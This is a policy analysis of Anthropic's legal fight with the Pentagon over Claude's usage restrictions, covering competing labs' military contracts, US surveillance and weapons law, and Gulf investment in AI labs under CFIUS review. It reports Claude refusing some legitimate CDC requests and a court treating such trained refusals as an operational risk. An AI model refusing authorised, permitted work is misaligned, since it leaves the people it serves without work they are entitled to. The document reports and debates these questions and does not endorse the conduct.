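This became a practical concern in September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found a security risk partly in the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which he wrote had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One restriction he described was Claude's inability to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Many safety frameworks require this kind of safeguard once a model crosses a weapons threshold.

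Katsas did not say that the Pentagon could exclude a lab for refusing to remove its bioweapon safeguards. But suppose a model crosses a lab's biological threshold, and a military research centre wants a version without filters to study defences. If the lab refuses, the Pentagon could argue that it cannot depend on a model that might decline an authorised task.

A milder case arose in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. So a lab and a government can adjust a safeguard for a legitimate user without fighting over who has the final word, at least when both want the same outcome.

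### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that the laws are separate authorities and that he made a separate designation under each. The company filed both challenges on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from national security systems | Lets federal agencies exclude risky suppliers of information technology |
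| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Safeguards | Written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; explanation to Congress | The same written finding; notice and a chance to respond, which an agency can delay in an emergency |
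| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September |

Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's public orders in an ordinary lawsuit in its home city. It had to take any challenge to a section 4713 exclusion directly to the D.C. Circuit, because Congress bars other courts from hearing those challenges.

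The small differences in wording mattered because an American company that insists on a contract term is plainly a "person" but is hard to call an "adversary". "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert", since it does not necessarily imply hostility.

### What the courts decided

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary injunction suspending Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. As she explained in her later judgment, the injunction neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor prevented it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

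On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply while the United States was at war with Iran. But they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026) and agreed to hear the case quickly.

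Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won almost everything. She held that section 3252 covers hidden acts of sabotage, and that arguing openly over a contract does not make a company a saboteur. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. The risk assessment itself included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

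Her findings about the technology badly weakened the Pentagon's case. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access, and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

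The Pentagon had also skipped important steps. Lin found no evidence that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures, and the letters to Congress did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who would have been more independent of the contract talks than Michael. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

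The government did win one significant point when Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin found that the company had not shown that he lacked any authority to give the order.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He cited the refusals trained into Claude and a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as it intended. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

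Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law dealt with suppliers that might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms, and that its history concerned hostile states (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

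### Where the two courts conflict

The two courts were interpreting different laws, so they could disagree about who counts as a supply-chain risk without contradicting each other, but they do contradict each other on free speech.

Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning, which relies mostly on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon excluded the company only after he refused the "all lawful uses" clause.

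This timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the designation, but weaker evidence that it was the only cause. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have spared the company. If she was right, the refusal cannot fully explain the designation. It explains even less about Hegseth's attempt to stop private companies from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

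The judges also described the overseas operation differently. Katsas saw a dispute that created real uncertainty in wartime. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use, and the company had done nothing to stop the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. A commander might still worry about what would happen next time, but one question followed by reassurance is weak evidence of a national security threat.

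Katsas's point about trained refusals is stronger because it does not depend on remote access. A restriction trained into a model stays there after the developer hands the model over. Testing should reveal many such restrictions before a model reaches a battlefield, but no set of tests can cover every situation. But that is true of any lab's model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

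On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat.

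The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing might settle the law but would probably come too late to save the contract. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September and expected to finish that month.

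### Should the government or the vendor decide?

The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was therefore mainly about who had the authority to rule these things out.

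The government's case starts with democratic control of the armed forces, since voters elect the president but not Amodei. If every supplier of software, engines and ammunition added its own moral conditions, soldiers would fight under a patchwork of private rules they might not know about until something failed.

Exceptions to red lines also pose a practical problem. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for the company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage terms, but requiring the military to request exceptions does give the company some say during an emergency.

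Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. But he accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business".

That concession greatly narrows the disagreement. Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor. The courts therefore had to decide how far beyond ending the contract the government could go, not whether Anthropic could force the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

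Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier's right to refuse is a small check on the state, and that punishing suppliers who use it destroys that check. If several companies refuse to help with something dubious, officials may have to defend it in public or drop it. But few boards will let their executives refuse if the company would also lose its other customers, and the public may then never learn that anyone had doubts.

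Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. Government lawyers replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. Anthropic's figure is a forecast by an interested party, so the true loss might have been smaller, but even a fraction of it would frighten a company with less money.

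The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's main argument, that the Pentagon may treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk and exclude that supplier, while Lin agreed with Anthropic's main argument, that the government may not punish a company for publicly explaining why it refused. The government's argument justifies choosing another vendor, but it is a much weaker reason to apply a label that Congress designed for saboteurs, unless ordinary procurement rules could not keep Claude out of military systems.

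The government argued that it needed the designation to deal with subcontractors, since a weapons maker might build Claude into its own product. This worry is reasonable, but Lin answered that the risk assessment had not mentioned it and that existing rules already address subcontractors who pose a risk. The Pentagon could also require unrestricted models in its contracts with weapons makers, which would solve the problem without accusing anyone of sabotage.

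### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns was only partly fair, because two of its main competitors have some language on the same subjects. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. All three have since accepted some form of the "all lawful uses" clause for classified work.

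OpenAI announced its deal hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic, and it published excerpts from the contract. A few days later, after criticism, it announced stronger wording on surveillance. The main evidence for Google and xAI comes from the press. The Information reported the terms of Google's agreement in April 2026, and Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard.

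| Lab | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | What the lab controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Banned | Mass surveillance banned | Nothing once the model is installed |
| OpenAI | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Runs the model in the cloud with its own safety systems; cleared staff stay involved |
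| Google | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance not intended without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful operations; helps adjust filters on request |
| xAI | No reported exception | No reported exception | Not reported |

OpenAI's terms are closest to Anthropic's on surveillance. The ban on using purchased data is valuable because data brokers sell records that the government would otherwise often need a warrant to obtain. But the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that officials call a by-product of something else, and the terms limit the ban by reference to existing law.

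The difference is greater on weapons. Anthropic's ban would have applied even if the Pentagon's rules allowed a fully autonomous weapon, while OpenAI's applies only where those rules require human control. OpenAI argues that its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpts partly support this, since they cite a dated version of the Pentagon's weapons directive. But the clause on human control refers more generally to what law, regulation or policy "requires", which leaves room for dispute if the policy changes.

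OpenAI may have a better chance than Anthropic of noticing misuse, because it keeps the model on cloud servers and runs its own safety checks. Anthropic had a stricter rule but no way to check whether it was followed. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff. He was writing as an angry competitor, and outsiders cannot test the claim without seeing how the system works on classified networks.

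Of the reported terms, Google's promise to adjust filters at the government's request matters most for capability thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold for hacking or biological weapons, those filters may be the main safeguard. The contract could then let a military customer weaken the protection that the threshold was supposed to trigger, although the reported terms do not make clear whether Google could refuse a dangerous request.

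These deals show that the Pentagon could get capable models elsewhere, which undermines any claim that it had to coerce Anthropic. They do not prove that the punishment of Anthropic frightened its rivals into agreeing. xAI accepted the clause before Hegseth's deadline, and Google had already dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance in February 2025.

### What US law allows

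No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They check, among other things, that the system will work as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can deactivate it if it fails. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

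The directive is therefore stricter than its critics sometimes suggest, but the Pentagon wrote it and can change it. Congress requires the defence secretary to report any change to the relevant committees within 30 days. Legislators might therefore learn of a looser rule after it had taken effect, and they would have to pass a law to reverse it.

The rules on surveillance come mostly from outside the Pentagon, which makes them much harder for a defence secretary to change. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The weakness of these rules is that they mainly limit how the government obtains information and place fewer limits on what it can work out from information it already holds.

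Government purchases of personal data are an example of the problem. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant to search the data for Americans' movements. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not. An analyst could once follow only a few people this way, but a capable model could combine location records, social media posts and purchase histories to build a file on almost everybody, which is the change Amodei had in mind.

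Constantin reports that a June 2026 presidential memo bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a sudden software change could kill soldiers. But it also means that a lab that discovers serious misuse cannot lawfully weaken or switch off the model unless the customer agrees.

### Is "lawful" a stable limit?

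A legal limit has advantages over a company's terms. Legislators debate it in public, it applies to every supplier, and it survives a change of management at the lab. Company limits can be fragile too. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during the negotiations, and a future chief executive could give up the rest.

The weakness of "lawful" is that the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what it means. For most purchases this hardly matters, because somebody who disagrees can go to court. But people under secret surveillance usually do not know they have anything to challenge, and judges are reluctant to second-guess military operations. In April, for example, the D.C. Circuit refused to intervene because of a war.

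The NSA's collection of telephone records shows how long a doubtful legal interpretation can last. From 2006 the agency collected data on the calls of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything, relying on a law about records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court approved. The public learned of the programme from leaked documents in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law had never authorised it. A supplier with an "all lawful uses" clause would have had no grounds to object during those years, even if its engineers had understood what the agency was doing.

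"Lawful" is therefore a fairly stable limit where a clear statute forbids something and an independent court can learn of violations. It is much less stable for autonomous weapons, where the main restraint is a policy that the customer can revise. Anthropic's two bans would have added the most protection for autonomous weapons and in the gaps in surveillance law.

European labs would have even less law to rely on. The EU's AI Act exempts any AI that serves only the armed forces or national security, so a lab that refused a military use would depend on its contract, as Constantin points out.

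A contract could reduce the problem without giving the lab a veto over military operations. It could include the rules in force at signing, so that later policy changes would apply to the lab's model only with the lab's consent. An inspector general or a court-appointed reviewer with security clearance could check the usage records and report violations to Congress. The lab would not need to see classified missions to know that someone outside the chain of command was checking them.

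## What happens when a foreign state's fund invests in a lab?

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic as a customer. A foreign government can try to influence a US lab by investing in it, although the Seoul commitments give that government no say in the lab's red lines. A state fund with a small stake rarely has the votes to change them, but a lab that needs the fund's money has a reason to listen. Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The US government can block such stakes or attach conditions to them if they threaten national security, but it is not known to consider how they might affect a lab's red lines.

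### Formal control and bargaining power

Suppose a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state, buys 4 per cent of Larkfield, the invented Californian lab with a bioweapon threshold. With 4 per cent of the votes, the fund cannot replace the directors or rewrite the safety framework. A board seat would give it more influence, because a director can argue against a delay before the chief executive decides on one. Investors in private companies also often negotiate vetoes over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company. A veto over changes to the safety framework would give the fund formal control over Larkfield's red lines despite its small stake.

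Information rights don't let an investor decide anything, but they can help it judge when to apply pressure. Large investors usually see accounts and budgets. If the fund also received technical briefings, its government might learn before Washington that a model had crossed Larkfield's threshold.

A fund can have bargaining power over a lab without any legal right. Suppose Larkfield refused to sell its model to the secret police of the state that owns the fund. The fund might then hint that it would skip next year's funding round. If Larkfield had already ordered chips because it expected that money, refusing the sale would be expensive. The threat is more credible if the fund also owns shares in Larkfield's rivals, because it can easily invest the money in them instead.

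The fund could also offer to pay for a data centre if Larkfield builds it in the fund's home country. To run its models there, Larkfield would have to keep a copy of the weights within reach of that country's police and courts. A data centre elsewhere can still make a lab depend on a state investor. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that Mistral, MGX and the state investment bank Bpifrance plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, with priority access for Mistral. Mistral had no published safety framework at the last count, so outsiders could hardly tell whether such an arrangement had changed its limits.

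Anthropic has made formal control by an outside investor nearly impossible. Its seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, and ordinary shareholders divide the rest. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Before its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic warned ordinary shareholders that they generally could not affect any result "regardless of how they vote", according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their votes would count for more if most of the founders could not agree, because the founders' share would then follow the split among ordinary shareholders.

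Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote. They and other suppliers have rights under contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company. Similarly, if Gulf investors have rights over a lab, that does not show they have used them to pressure it.

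### How CFIUS reviews an investment

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose other members include the Departments of Defense, Commerce, State and Justice. The committee first checks whether it has the power to review a deal. It can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of a US business. "Control" means the power to decide important matters, which an investor may have with far less than half the shares. A 2018 law extended the committee's power to "certain non-controlling investments", according to the Treasury, as quoted by EnterpriseAM.

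These smaller investments must be in a business that deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. They must also give the foreign investor at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate someone
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

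CFIUS review has no minimum stake size. If the fund buys 4 per cent of Larkfield and sees only its financial accounts, the stake is passive and CFIUS probably cannot review it. If Larkfield also gives the fund a board observer seat, CFIUS can review the stake, provided that Larkfield counts as a sensitive business. An AI lab could qualify because of the personal data it holds on its users. It could also qualify because of its technology, but that depends largely on US export control lists, so a very capable model is not automatically "critical technology".

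Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file if exporting the company's critical technology to the investor would require a licence. They must also file if a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of an investor that is acquiring at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business. Larkfield's fund would fall far below the 25 per cent threshold. But CFIUS can open a review on its own initiative, even after the investment is complete, so many investors file voluntarily to remove the risk of a forced sale.

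A full review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. Officials consider whether the investor has the intention and ability to cause harm, how vulnerable the US business is, and how serious the consequences would be. If they find a risk they can reduce, they negotiate a binding contract with the companies, called a mitigation agreement. It might bar the investor from technical information, allow only US citizens to handle certain data, and require the companies to pay for an outside monitor. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching its agreement, partly by failing to prevent unauthorised access to data.

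If no agreement is enough to address the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The president may block the deal or order the investor to sell if there is credible evidence that the investor might harm national security and if other laws do not deal with the danger adequately. Courts cannot review the president's findings, but they can review the procedure. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that a company must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. Few cases reach the president, because companies usually change or abandon a deal once they know CFIUS objects.

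### A faster review for trusted investors

President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 welcomed passive foreign investment and promised allies a faster route for larger stakes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the policy explicitly includes sovereign wealth funds if they avoid partnering with foreign adversaries of the United States. That May, the Treasury announced a Known Investor Program, under which CFIUS would collect information from willing investors before they file a deal. The department published a detailed proposal in February 2026 and took comments until 18 March, according to the trade lawyers Diaz and Pirson.

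According to the legal publisher Mondaq, investors would show that they meet this condition by disclosing their partners and business in adversary countries, any foreign government subsidies or contracts, and the sources of their hardware and software. For a Gulf fund, these disclosures would mainly be about China. They could reveal a partnership with a Chinese chip maker, but not whether the fund intended to press a lab to loosen a limit on surveillance.

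The proposal had support even from China hawks. Swift and Soh (2026) welcomed a faster process on behalf of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, but stressed in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* that the committee must keep its ability to address national security risks. A faster process need not weaken a review, because officials who already know who controls a fund can spend more of the 45 days examining the rights it is buying.

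### What happened to G42 at Cerebras

Cerebras, a Californian company that makes unusually large AI chips, planned to list on the stock market in 2024. G42 was both an investor and a customer, and its purchases made up 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of that year. A national security review of a $335 million investment by G42 delayed the listing, according to Verdict. Reuters reported that US officials were again worried that American technology could reach China.

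G42 and Cerebras had notified CFIUS voluntarily because G42 planned to buy voting shares. G42 then agreed to take non-voting shares, which Cerebras said would not require a review, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. Cerebras announced in 2025 that it had obtained CFIUS clearance. The committee does not publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it approved the new arrangement or concluded that it had nothing left to review.

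By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, and Reuters could not learn why. But G42 was still Cerebras's biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). So G42 probably kept its main source of influence after giving up its votes and, apparently, its shares, because a company that depends on one buyer for most of its income has good reason to please that buyer.

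Some non-voting shares can also gain votes later. Cerebras (2026) told investors in its next listing document that each non-voting share could convert into an ordinary share with one vote. Anthropic's non-voting shares convert when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the original investor can't gain votes through conversion. A reviewer who approves a stake because it has no votes needs to know which of these terms applies.

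### The reported forced sale at Rain AI

Rain AI was a much smaller chip company whose backers included Sam Altman. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor when Rain AI raised $25 million in 2022. CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the deal, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

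No public order confirms this account. Firstpost reported that Altman, Rain AI and both investment firms declined to comment, and CFIUS said only that it would take necessary action within its authority. If the sources are right, the committee is willing to force a state-linked investor out of a young company even when the investment is fairly small. But the case concerned access to chip designs, and Rain AI did not make models that would need a capability threshold.

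### What Gulf funds own in US labs

Gulf states have since invested far larger amounts in the labs themselves. The table gives the total each lab raised from all investors in a round, not the Gulf fund's contribution. The figures come from Varghese, from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) and, for Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, from the business news service Zawya.

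| Lab | Gulf investor | Investments | Rights attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX | Co-led $30 billion round, February 2026; joined $65 billion round, May 2026; bought more at the listing in November | One vote per share for those bought at the listing; otherwise not reported |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Joined $13 billion round, September 2025, and both 2026 rounds | Not reported |
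| OpenAI | MGX | Co-led $122 billion round, March 2026, its fifth follow-on investment | Not reported |
| xAI | MGX | Joined $20 billion round, January 2026, before xAI merged with SpaceX | Not reported |

MGX has not said what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but reported figures give a rough lower limit. A spokesperson said the stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5 per cent of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares, worth about $1.65 trillion at that price. The stake must be worth more than the gain on it, so MGX owned more than 1 per cent, though the holding carried almost no formal power.

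No CFIUS review of the Gulf stakes in Anthropic is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the law keeps filings confidential. A review of stakes in OpenAI or xAI would be confidential too. Passive stakes might not have needed a review.

Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes. He therefore oversees investments in three competing American labs and in a lab of his own. If MGX received technical information from all three, he could compare their progress better than almost anyone outside the US government. None of the accounts of these investments reports that MGX receives such information.

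### Why Anthropic accepted Gulf money

In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, another Gulf state's fund, bought about $500 million of the shares. This gave that state an indirect stake in Anthropic, although the payment went to FTX's creditors rather than to the lab.

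Dario Amodei told staff on 20 July 2025 that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that in the leaked message he estimated the Middle East had "$100B or more" to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He admitted that the deals would enrich dictators. The American Bazaar quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

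Amodei wanted purely financial investment that gave the Gulf states no control. He recognised that an implied promise of money in later rounds would still give them some soft power. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and to refuse if investors asked for any. This policy is sensible for a lab with several sources of money, but it is harder to follow when the other sources are no longer available.

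Critics mostly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the message with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) made a similar complaint about a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic warned that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company.

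The accusation has some merit, since Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian AI focus on China. But Anthropic also distinguishes control from a minority stake when dealing with China. In September 2025 it stopped selling its services to companies more than half Chinese-owned, because Beijing could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. MGX has no comparable power over Anthropic. Amodei's main reason for taking the money is a harder problem. He argued, much as labs did when they weakened their pledges to pause, that a careful developer must keep up with less careful ones. A lab that accepts this reasoning for investment may also accept it when an investor asks for a concession.

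### China's veto over Manus

China has used investment screening to claim authority over an AI company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents for tasks such as research and coding, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company and started adding its technology to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In January 2026, China's planning agency opened a security review, citing possible data transfers and foreign ownership of services that operate in China, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

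On 27 April 2026 the agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company under investment rules that took effect in 2021.

Quartz (2026) reported that reversing the deal was difficult because Meta had already paid and Manus's staff had joined Meta. Around the same time, Chinese agencies told the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American investment without permission. Officials therefore want a say over both minority stakes in domestic labs and takeovers of companies that have left China.

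The Seoul definition counts only a company's headquarters, so Manus's home government would be Singapore's. Manus was not a signatory and built its product largely on other companies' models, so it had no capability threshold for either government to advise on. But a lab that moved from Beijing to escape a bad threshold could meet the same obstacle. China based its claim on where the technology and the people had come from, and it could pressure founders whose families, investors or former colleagues were still in China. Its stated concerns were data and ownership, not how safely Meta would run the agents.

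### Does minority money without votes change anything?

CFIUS asks whether a foreign investor could harm US security, and nothing known about its reviews shows that it tests a lab's capability thresholds. It could protect those thresholds indirectly. For example, if Larkfield had promised the fund a say in when to release models, a mitigation agreement could cancel that promise. But Larkfield could have a dangerously loose bioweapon threshold and still pass the review, as long as the fund had no access to its technology. A lab with only American investors would not face a review.

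CFIUS also has little reason to act when the people at risk live outside the United States. A Gulf fund might press a lab to let police in the fund's home country use a model to track dissidents. That would loosen the lab's limits on use and could do serious harm, but CFIUS might see no threat to the United States.

A minority stake without votes gives an investor little influence over Anthropic's formal decisions, and an investor might argue that CFIUS therefore has nothing to fix. MGX can't outvote the founders or choose the Trust's directors, and even Amazon, with a much larger stake, has no general vote. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the same month that MGX co-led its funding round, so dependence on investors did not stop it from making an expensive decision over its use limits. But Abu Dhabi had no obvious reason to oppose that refusal, so the episode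 is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a request from MGX itself.

Anthropic needs any single investor less than it did in 2025. It had $131 billion in cash when it applied to list its shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), and Zinner puts its proceeds from the November share sales at about $117 billion. Together these sums are more than three times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a longer period, but it can now raise money from thousands of public shareholders.

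The reply is less convincing for a private lab that has no founders' share, few other backers and a data centre to pay for. Such a lab could keep every vote and still raise a threshold because its largest investor was impatient, and no document would record why. The lab could make this harder by publishing its side agreements with state investors, including information rights and promises about where it will build. CFIUS could ask for the same documents when it has the power to review a stake, but a verbal hint about the next funding round would not appear in them.

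## Can another country's export controls take the place of a home government's limits?

CFIUS can act only when foreign money comes into an American company. Export controls give the US government power over labs abroad, because most of them want chips that American companies design. That power helped persuade G42 to give up Chinese equipment and accept American monitoring. The government has also used it to cut Zhipu off from American technology. But the main US chip rules restrict where hardware goes and who uses it, not what a lab's models can do, so a lab could comply with all of them and still have no bioweapon threshold.

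### How American rules reach a foreign lab

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. The rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a dealer in Dubai may need American permission to resell a server to a customer in Shanghai, or even to another customer in Dubai. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips.

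Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends mainly on four things:

- **The chip's power.** The Bureau calculates a score called total processing performance. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800.
- **The destination.** The Bureau sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China.
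- **The recipient.** The Entity List names foreign organisations that the government considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled items, and the Bureau usually refuses.
- **The recipient's parent company.** Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced chips to any company with its head office in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent, the one at the top of the chain of ownership, has its head office there.

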